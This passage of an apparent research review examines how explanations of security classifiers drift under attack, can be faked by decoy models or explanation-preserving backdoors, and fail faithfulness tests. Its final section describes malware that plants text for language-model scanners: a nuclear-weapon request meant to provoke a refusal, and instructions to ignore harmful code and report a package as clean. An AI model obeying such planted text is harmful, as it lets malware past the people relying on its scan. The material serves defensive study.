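A more practical problem for an analyst is that the attack might change which features are at the top of the list. One could measure this by taking only the inputs whose verdict didn't change and counting how many of the top ten features stayed the same. That would also score both tree models in the same units. Rajhans and Khawarey write that small perturbations can reorder a model's apparent reasons, but they report the size and growth of the drift, not the order of the features.

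Explanations can also be unstable when nobody is attacking. Vourganas and Michala (2026), in *Stabilising Explainability Fragility in Cybersecurity AI*, argue that correlated features in intrusion datasets inflate the variance of attributions. If two features always have the same value, a linear model can give all the weight to one, all to the other, or half to each. Its predictions will be the same in all three cases, but SHAP will give three different explanations. Byte and packet counts are strongly correlated, so retraining an intrusion detector could similarly change its explanations even if its accuracy stayed the same. A study of drift under attack would be more informative if it compared that drift with this ordinary variation.

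Drift might also help to reveal an attack. *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* tests it as a secondary warning sign for two neural networks that process sequences of network traffic. In deployment, however, a defender sees only the altered traffic and cannot compare it with the original. An alarm based on drift would need another reference, such as the usual attributions for that kind of traffic. An attacker could try to imitate those, as with the SHAP alarm in the previous section.

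### What adversarial training gained and cost

Rajhans and Khawarey hardened the neural network by adding FGSM samples with a limit of 0.05 to its training data. For the tree models, they used Square Attack samples with the full limit of 0.30, equal in number to a quarter of the training set. The table shows the change in RI under the attack used for training, but the paper gives only one range for the neural network.

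| Model and data | Change in RI | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, both datasets | +0.08 to +0.12 | −2% to −4% |
| XGBoost, phishing | +0.383 | −0.001 |
| Random forest, phishing | −0.049 | −0.004 |
| XGBoost, UNSW-NB15 | +0.075 | not stated in the text |
| Random forest, UNSW-NB15 | +0.156 | −0.007 |

Retraining XGBoost on phishing data raised its RI under Square Attack from 0.372 to 0.755 with little loss of accuracy, equivalent to about two more errors in a test set of 2,000 pages. (The starting score here differs slightly from the 0.362 in the main table.) However, its RI under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that retraining made the model's output smoother, which gave ZOO a gradient to follow. If so, the model was no weaker after retraining, and its earlier score under ZOO was too high.

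After hardening, the random forest for phishing was less robust to the attack it had trained on. Rajhans and Khawarey blame the large training limit, which they think shifted the decision boundary too far for a model that was already fairly robust. They didn't test a smaller limit. The drop might also be partly chance, because two measurements of the forest before hardening, 0.793 and 0.769, differ by about half the size of the drop.

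A detector can also remain close to useless even after its RI rises. On UNSW-NB15, hardening raised the forest's RI from 0.184 to 0.340 and made its accuracy fall more gradually as the limit increased, but accuracy was still only 0.32 at a limit of 0.167 and 0.07 at 0.30.

The paper doesn't report an ESI for any hardened model, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training makes a detector's explanations more stable, although its design was well suited to test this.

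### Two versions of the phishing results

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) first reported the neural-network experiments in a February conference paper, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*. That paper describes 11,000 phishing samples with 30 features and a clean accuracy of 0.91. The July paper presents the same experiments as its starting point, but lists 10,000 samples, 48 features and an accuracy of 0.857.

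The feature count looks like a mistake in the February description. Both papers cite the same Kaggle dataset, which is credited in a data catalogue entry, *shashwatwork phishing dataset for machine learning*, to Tan's *Phishing Dataset for Machine Learning* (2018). Tan's dataset has 48 features for 5,000 phishing and 5,000 legitimate pages, as in the July paper. The February figures fit a different collection, Mohammad and McCluskey's *Phishing Websites* (2015), which has 11,055 entries and 30 features. Nearly the same redirect feature also stands out in both sets of results, so Rajhans and Khawarey probably used Tan's data both times and described the wrong dataset in February.

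That wouldn't explain the difference in accuracy. Both papers describe a network of the same size, trained for the same number of passes through the data. The February results are averages of three runs, but neither paper explains the five-point difference. Clean accuracy also differs on UNSW-NB15 (0.74 and 0.774), yet the RI values are identical to three decimal places. This is odd, because each RI includes the clean accuracy as the starting point of its curve.

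In the February results, the UNSW-NB15 network had a clean accuracy of 0.73 after adversarial training but an RI of 0.92 under PGD. For the average to be that high, accuracy under attack would have to be about 0.93, which would mean the attack made the detector much more accurate. Either the table contains an error or the network had learned to recognise traces of the attack itself. The July paper reports a smaller gain of 0.08 to 0.12, which is easier to believe, but doesn't mention the earlier figure.

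The July description of UNSW-NB15 lists the 82,332 records as the official training set, but UNSW, the university that published the data, gives that number for the test set and 175,341 for training. The paper's column count also implies that only the two label columns were removed. One of the remaining columns is a row number, according to the file listing in *UNSW-NB15*. If the file is sorted by class, a detector could use the row number to guess the class. However, the paper refers elsewhere to 42 features, so the row number may have been removed too.

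### Changes that real pages and traffic can't make

All five attacks worked purely in feature space and changed each feature independently. In network data, the number of packets limits the number of bytes, so changing one without the other can describe traffic that couldn't exist. NF-ToN-IoT also stores the network protocol as a code number, such as 6 for TCP, so a small change in the number doesn't represent a small change in the protocol.

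Rajhans and Khawarey consider the phishing test more realistic, because phishers build their own pages and can change most of the features. But they describe those features as having two or three possible values, and a limit of 0.30 standard deviations is too small to change one value into another. If a share $p$ of pages has a yes-or-no feature, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\le 0.5 ,$$

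so going from 0 to 1 takes at least two standard deviations. The attack could only turn a 0 into something like 0.15, which no page can have. (Some of the features, such as the number of dashes in an address, are evidently counts, where a whole step might be small enough.) Meanwhile a real phisher could switch the feature completely, which the test didn't allow.

This may account for part of XGBoost's poor result on phishing pages. A change of 0.15 would not cross a split at the midpoint between 0 and 1, but it would cross one just below 1. The paper doesn't report where the splits were. If XGBoost's splits were close to the real values and the forest's were not, rounding every feature to a possible value before classifying the page might remove much of the weakness without reducing clean accuracy.

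Rajhans and Khawarey's robustness figures can err in either direction, as in other feature-space tests, although they call them conservative upper bounds on how hard a realistic attack would be. The small query budgets and the low limit on each change can make a detector look more robust than it is. The samples were also small, with 300 inputs for most attacks and 120 for HopSkipJump. When accuracy is near 0.5, the standard errors are about 3 and 5 percentage points, respectively. Sampling error of that size can't explain the gap between ZOO and Square Attack, but it could easily explain a difference of a few percentage points between two models.

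## Explanations that mislead the analyst

The ESI in the previous section tracks how attributions change as an attack grows, but it can't show whether the original attributions were correct. An unfaithful explanation can lead an analyst to dismiss a real alert or trust a detector that has learned the wrong thing. Explanations can mislead by accident, when the method behind them is poorly suited to software, or through deliberate tampering with the model, its training or the file. Malware can also contain text intended to influence language models that explain files in prose.

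### Testing faithfulness by removing features

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) compared six explanation methods on rebuilt versions of four research systems, all neural networks. Three detect malware: one uses Drebin's features, one uses 135 features of PDF files, and one uses the raw code of Android apps. The fourth looks for vulnerabilities in source code.

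Nobody has a list of correct explanations to check against, so they tested faithfulness by removal. They took the $k$ features that a method ranked highest, set them to zero, and recorded the score that the network still gave to its original verdict $c$:

$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x)=f_c(x\mid x_1=0,\dots,x_k=0).$$

If the method has found the features that matter, this score falls quickly as $k$ grows, so a smaller area under the curve is better. They also ran each method several times on the same file and measured how much the top ten features, or the top 50 for raw code, overlapped between runs. The table gives the area and then the overlap, where 1 means identical lists.

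| Method | Drebin features | PDF files | Raw Android code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.580 / 0.48 | 0.257 / 0.45 | 0.919 / 0.04 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 / 0.42 | 0.405 / 0.30 | 0.983 / 0.02 |
| SHAP | 0.891 / 0.26 | 0.565 / 0.41 | 0.966 / 0.01 |
| Gradient | 0.472 / 1 | 0.213 / 1 | 0.858 / 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 / 1 | 0.206 / 1 | 0.499 / 1 |
| LRP | 0.474 / 1 | 0.213 / 1 | 0.504 / 1 |

LIME, LEMNA and SHAP need only the network's outputs. LEMNA resembles LIME but fits a mixture of linear models. Three other methods use the network's internals. One of them, LRP, passes the score back through the layers. These three were more faithful on all three malware detectors, although LIME matched the best of them on the source-code system. Two runs of SHAP on the same app shared, on average, fewer than three of their top ten features, so an analyst who reran the explanation might investigate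 something else.

The SHAP results are for Kernel SHAP. Much of its instability is probably sampling error, which more samples would reduce, and Tree SHAP doesn't sample. The last three methods are deterministic, so their overlap is perfect whether or not their explanations are right. The removal test also favours Integrated Gradients if that method uses an all-zero baseline, because both then measure the difference from an empty file.

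The sampling methods sometimes produced no explanation. For one benign app, SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero. These methods learn from variants that change the verdict, but removing features from a benign app rarely makes it look malicious. Only 31% of the benign apps with Drebin features had at least 5% of their variants classified as malicious. The same problem could affect malware that the detector has missed, where an analyst might most want to know why the verdict was benign.

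Warnecke and colleagues also tried training a substitute for a detector that people can only query, then explaining the substitute instead. Its top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 0.7 on Drebin's features and 0.55 on PDFs. That overlap was higher than for most sampling methods, but the near-perfect correlations that Rosenberg and colleagues found across all features would suggest a much higher one.

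Even a faithful explanation can mislead an analyst who reads it as evidence about the file. For several benign apps, the explanations listed the touchscreen, the launcher event and the internet permission. The network relied on these features, but they are also common in malware.

### What SHAP puts in place of a missing feature

SHAP compares scores with and without a feature, but a detector needs a value for every feature, so something has to stand in for the missing ones. Interventional SHAP takes their values from other files, whatever the known features are. Conditional SHAP takes them only from files that share the known values. If $Z$ stands for the missing features of a randomly chosen file, the two versions define the score for a known set $S$ as

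$$v_{\mathrm{int}}(S)=\mathbb E_Z\bigl[f(x_S,Z)\bigr],\qquad v_{\mathrm{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) argue that both versions can mislead an analyst. The interventional version relies on unrealistic combinations of values, such as one program's header with another's imports. They prove that these combinations follow a different distribution from real files whenever the groups of features depend on each other.

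The conditional version avoids hybrids but can credit features that the detector ignores. For example, a hypothetical detector might score files 0.9 if they have high entropy, meaning that their bytes look random, and 0.1 otherwise. It ignores whether a file has few readable strings. An analyst wants an explanation for a file with both properties and has two collections of files to compute it from. Half the files in each collection have high entropy. Among files with few readable strings, the share with high entropy is 90% in the first collection and 30% in the second.

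| Version of SHAP | High entropy | Few strings |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either collection | 0.40 | 0 |
| Conditional, first collection | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Conditional, second collection | 0.48 | −0.08 |

The detector is the same in every row. Conditional SHAP gives the strings credit because they help predict the entropy, and the sign of that credit depends on the collection. Interventional SHAP gives them zero because changing a feature the detector doesn't use never changes the score. The interventional version is therefore the right one here for finding which features a detector uses, even though it relies on artificial files.

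Duplicated information causes a related problem. Suppose $m$ features carry exactly the same information and the detector uses only one of them. In each order in which conditional SHAP reveals the features, the first of the $m$ gets all the credit because the others add no information. Each comes first in $1/m$ of the orders, so they all receive equal credit, even though the detector ignores all but one.

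Mohseni and colleagues measured dependence between feature groups in both EMBER datasets and in BODMAS, another collection of Windows programs. In BODMAS and EMBER's second edition, byte counts, strings and entropy were correlated. In EMBER2024, headers, imports, signatures and data directories were informative mainly in combination. The research detectors they trained all performed well, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.953 and 0.996.

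Mohseni and colleagues then added exact copies of features to EMBER's second edition. With 20 features and one copy of each, the originals' total attribution in a LightGBM model fell from 4.08 to 2.06, close to the predicted half, and the copies received 2.26. As they added up to 100 copies per feature group, the originals lost on average 44.6% of their attribution in LightGBM and 37.9% in XGBoost. XGBoost was much less predictable, with some groups losing over 80% and others gaining slightly. They state that detection performance didn't change, but give no performance figure for the models with copies.

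The paper describes the detector as fixed throughout, but it explains the results by how each program chooses between identical features when it builds its trees, which implies that the models were retrained with the copies included. If so, the new trees do use the copies, and SHAP is right to credit them. The experiment would then show only that retraining with correlated features can change the explanations, as in the previous section, and not that SHAP credits features a detector ignores.

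An analyst could still misinterpret either explanation, because a low attribution might only mean that other features record the same thing, as with the botnet detector's two length features. Summing the attributions of related features helps to check this. In the 20-feature test, the originals and copies together received a total attribution of 4.32, only 6% more than the originals had received alone.

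### A model owner who recognises the questions

Someone who sells a detector may let customers query it but not inspect it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest owner could use this to hide what a model relies on. LIME and Kernel SHAP both score artificial variants of an input, and these variants look so unlike real data that a second classifier can learn to recognise them. The owner then deploys a combined model,

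$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks artificial,}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ makes the real decisions and $\psi$ is a harmless decoy. Since most of the queries go to the decoy, the explanation mostly describes the decoy.

"Fooling LIME and SHAP" describes tests on crime and credit data with models that decided real cases purely by race or gender but switched to a decoy rule on the artificial inputs the explanation methods generate. When the decoy used one innocuous feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every test record in two datasets and for 91% in the third. SHAP was harder to fool. The sensitive feature lost first place in 84% to 100% of records with a one-feature decoy, and in 67% to 71% with a two-feature decoy.

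The combined model built to deceive SHAP agreed with $f$ on only 75% to 91% of real records, presumably because it mistook some of them for artificial ones and sent them to the decoy. A vendor who hid its detector's reasoning this way could therefore make the detector less accurate on customers' files.

Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, repeated the attack on research models for phishing, malware, network intrusion and fraudulent online shops. They report that it worked for every dataset and all four model types, and that accuracy stayed close to the original models'. In their published example, a neural network for detecting fraudulent shops relied on whether a site's domain was young. SHAP ranked this feature first for more than 60% of sites before the attack, and usually lower afterwards. LIME always ranked it third before the attack, but afterwards it dropped out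 of the top five.

Two other attacks require control over the audit or the model. In the first, the attacker leaves the detector unchanged but chooses the background files from which SHAP takes its stand-in values. This reversed the sign of the attribution for failed logins in a linear intrusion detector, but barely changed that feature's importance under the versions of SHAP for trees and for arbitrary models. The second attack, Makrut, retrains the detector to mislead LIME. It reduced the average relevance of failed logins from 0.35 to 0.14, but the detector's F1 score fell from 82.1% to 76.9%.

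An auditor with the complete model could find the decoy directly. An auditor who can only query the model might compare LIME and SHAP explanations, because Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP. But Mia and Pritom fooled both methods by training a single recogniser on the input variants that both generate. The auditor can also check whether the background files were deliberately selected by comparing the detector's scores on them with its scores on a fresh random sample, but this requires independent access to the original data.

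*SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the decoy attack. But the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) cites experiments in which customers with remote access to a company's model would have needed impractically many queries to detect manipulated explanations.

### A backdoor with a harmless explanation

The backdoors in the poisoning section changed only the verdict. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) demonstrates a backdoor that also falsifies the model's explanation. The attacker must control the training process, which requires more access than submitting files to a threat feed.

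The attacker starts with a working model and continues training it on a mixture of ordinary and marked inputs. For each input $x$ with label $y$, training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\,d\bigl(h(x;\theta),\,r_x\bigr).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, $h(x;\theta)$ is the current model's explanation for $x$, $r_x$ is the explanation the attacker wants, and $d$ measures how much they differ. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. For an ordinary app, $r_x$ is the original model's explanation, while for marked malware the label is "benign" and $r_x$ is a list of harmless features.

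Noppel and colleagues tested this on a research neural network that used Drebin's features, with apps from 2014 for training and apps from 2015 and 2016 for testing. The pattern was ten web addresses that were rare in the training data. The harmless list contained the ten most common features of benign apps, including the internet permission and the launcher event. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Original model | Backdoored model |
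|---|---|---|
| F1, unmarked apps | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 65.9 | 57.4 |
| Unmarked malware caught | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| Marked malware missed | 29.8 | 100 |
| Overlap with the attacker's ten features, marked apps | – | 99.9 |

Although F1 barely changed, a careful tester could notice a shift in the new model's verdicts. Noppel and colleagues write that the model leans towards benign verdicts, but judging by the table, it raises about a third more alarms on unmarked apps. Its explanations for those apps stayed close to the original ones, with an 88% overlap in the top ten features.

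Checking whether the listed features are in the app would not help an analyst much, because malware often has the same common features. The attack was limited to gradient explanations, and in separate experiments on images, a backdoor trained to fool one explanation method didn't reliably fool others. Using several methods might therefore expose such a backdoor, though an attacker could train against several at once. Noppel and colleagues tested neither idea. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence against this kind of backdoor.

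Noppel and colleagues showed that a backdoor can undermine a defence that relies on explanations. SentiNet looks for backdoors in image classifiers by cutting out the region that an explanation highlights and pasting it onto other images. A classifier trained on SentiNet's measurements recognised images with an ordinary backdoor pattern at least 97% of the time. When the backdoor also preserved the original explanation, accuracy fell to at most 66.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The SHAP-based alarms described earlier could have the same weakness if an attacker controls the model's training.

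### When the attacker controls only the file

Most malware authors can't touch the detector or its training. But if they expect the detector to catch their file, they could still try to change the explanation so that an analyst takes the alert for a false alarm. Let $g(x)$ be the explanation of an input, $e_t$ the explanation the attacker wants, and $d_e$ and $d_p$ measures of distance. The attacker then looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

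$$d_e\bigl(g(x+\delta),\,e_t\bigr)+\gamma\,d_p\bigl(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\bigr).$$

The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, keeps the classifier's prediction the same. This works well on images, but Warnecke and colleagues pointed out that binary features and the need to keep programs working make it harder in security.

*Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2020) presents an attack on explanation methods for security data that needs only queries to the model. According to Mia and Pritom, the version that preserves the model's verdict succeeded at least 97.5% of the time in a test on 1,000 Drebin malware samples.

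Mia and Pritom had no code from the original study, so they wrote their own version of the attack and tried it on 50 samples from each of their four datasets. It failed on every sample from three datasets and succeeded on four of the 50 (8%) from the fraudulent shops dataset. In the one success they show, the attack hardly changed the order of the features, and the rank correlation between the two explanations was 0.975. The attack also gave fractional values to features that count characters, and it took up to 22 hours for 50 samples.

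These failures don't refute the original result, because the new version used different data and code and could change only numerical features. But the two success rates differ so much that the attack's strength remains uncertain. Mia and Pritom also tried to change a file's SHAP values by altering its features with a genetic algorithm. The rank correlations stayed above 0.92, and the few changes in rank were mostly swaps between neighbouring features. In their experiments, people with influence over the model or the audit could falsify explanations much more easily than people who could only alter a file.

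### Malware with text for a language model

When a language model describes a suspicious script in prose, the malware's author can manipulate that description much more easily than a set of attributions. Instead of calculating how a change will move hundreds of attributions, the author can put instructions for the model in the script. This is called prompt injection, and it can work because the model reads whatever text is in the file and has no dependable way to separate it from its operator's instructions.

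In 2026, the security company ESET described an example that it named GuardBreaker. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used a malicious script in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. Language models usually refuse such requests, and ESET concluded that the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse and stop before reaching the malicious code. The comment had no effect when the script ran. The code downloaded MATCHBOIL, which the group uses to install further malware. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* adds that the group usually targets the transport and energy sectors.

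ESET doesn't report that the comment stopped any scanner, so the case shows only that attackers are trying this. ESET also cites a malicious software package containing instructions for any model that analysed it to ignore the harmful code and report the package as clean. Another package repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the limited amount of text that a model can process at once.

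GuardBreaker is meant to stop the model from explaining the code at all, while the first package is meant to produce a false explanation. A refusal is easier to handle if the scanning system flags the file for closer inspection, but dangerous if the system lets through any file that produces no warning. ESET recommends further checks whenever a model gives no answer, and advises against letting any single language model decide that code is safe. ESET sells security services that would carry out such checks, but its advice follows from how the attack works.

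Limiting the language model's input should also help. In the Magecart detector described earlier, the language model received SHAP values and a list of matched behaviours, so a comment in the script would have had no obvious way to reach it. This would be less safe with Drebin's features, because they include component names and web addresses that the malware's author chooses.

### Whether explanations help analysts

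There is much less evidence about analysts than about explanation methods. Nadeem and colleagues found that few studies involve users, and the same is true of the work in this section. None of the experiments measured how well analysts judged alerts. The researchers either calculated scores for the explanations or read them themselves.

Some of these scores do reflect an analyst's workload. For one malicious Android app, Warnecke and colleagues counted the instructions whose relevance exceeded a fifth of the maximum. LRP marked 14 and LEMNA marked 2,048, far too many to check by hand. But a short list of features isn't always useful to an analyst. In explanations for the system that finds vulnerabilities in source code, many of the highlighted items were semicolons, brackets and equals signs. Warnecke and colleagues concluded that a human analyst would struggle to benefit from them.

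Mia and Pritom cite research in which people relied more on a model's predictive accuracy than on its explanations. They infer that users who trust an accurate model will also trust its false explanations. The finding could equally mean that false explanations do little harm, because people pay little attention to them.

An experiment could settle this by giving analysts the same files with no explanation, a faithful one or a falsified one, and recording their decisions and how long they took. It would need to include files the detector got wrong, since even a faithful explanation might persuade analysts to accept a mistaken verdict. The harmless features that Noppel and colleagues planted would be worth testing because an analyst might find them reassuring or wonder why a detector would clear an app for having internet access.
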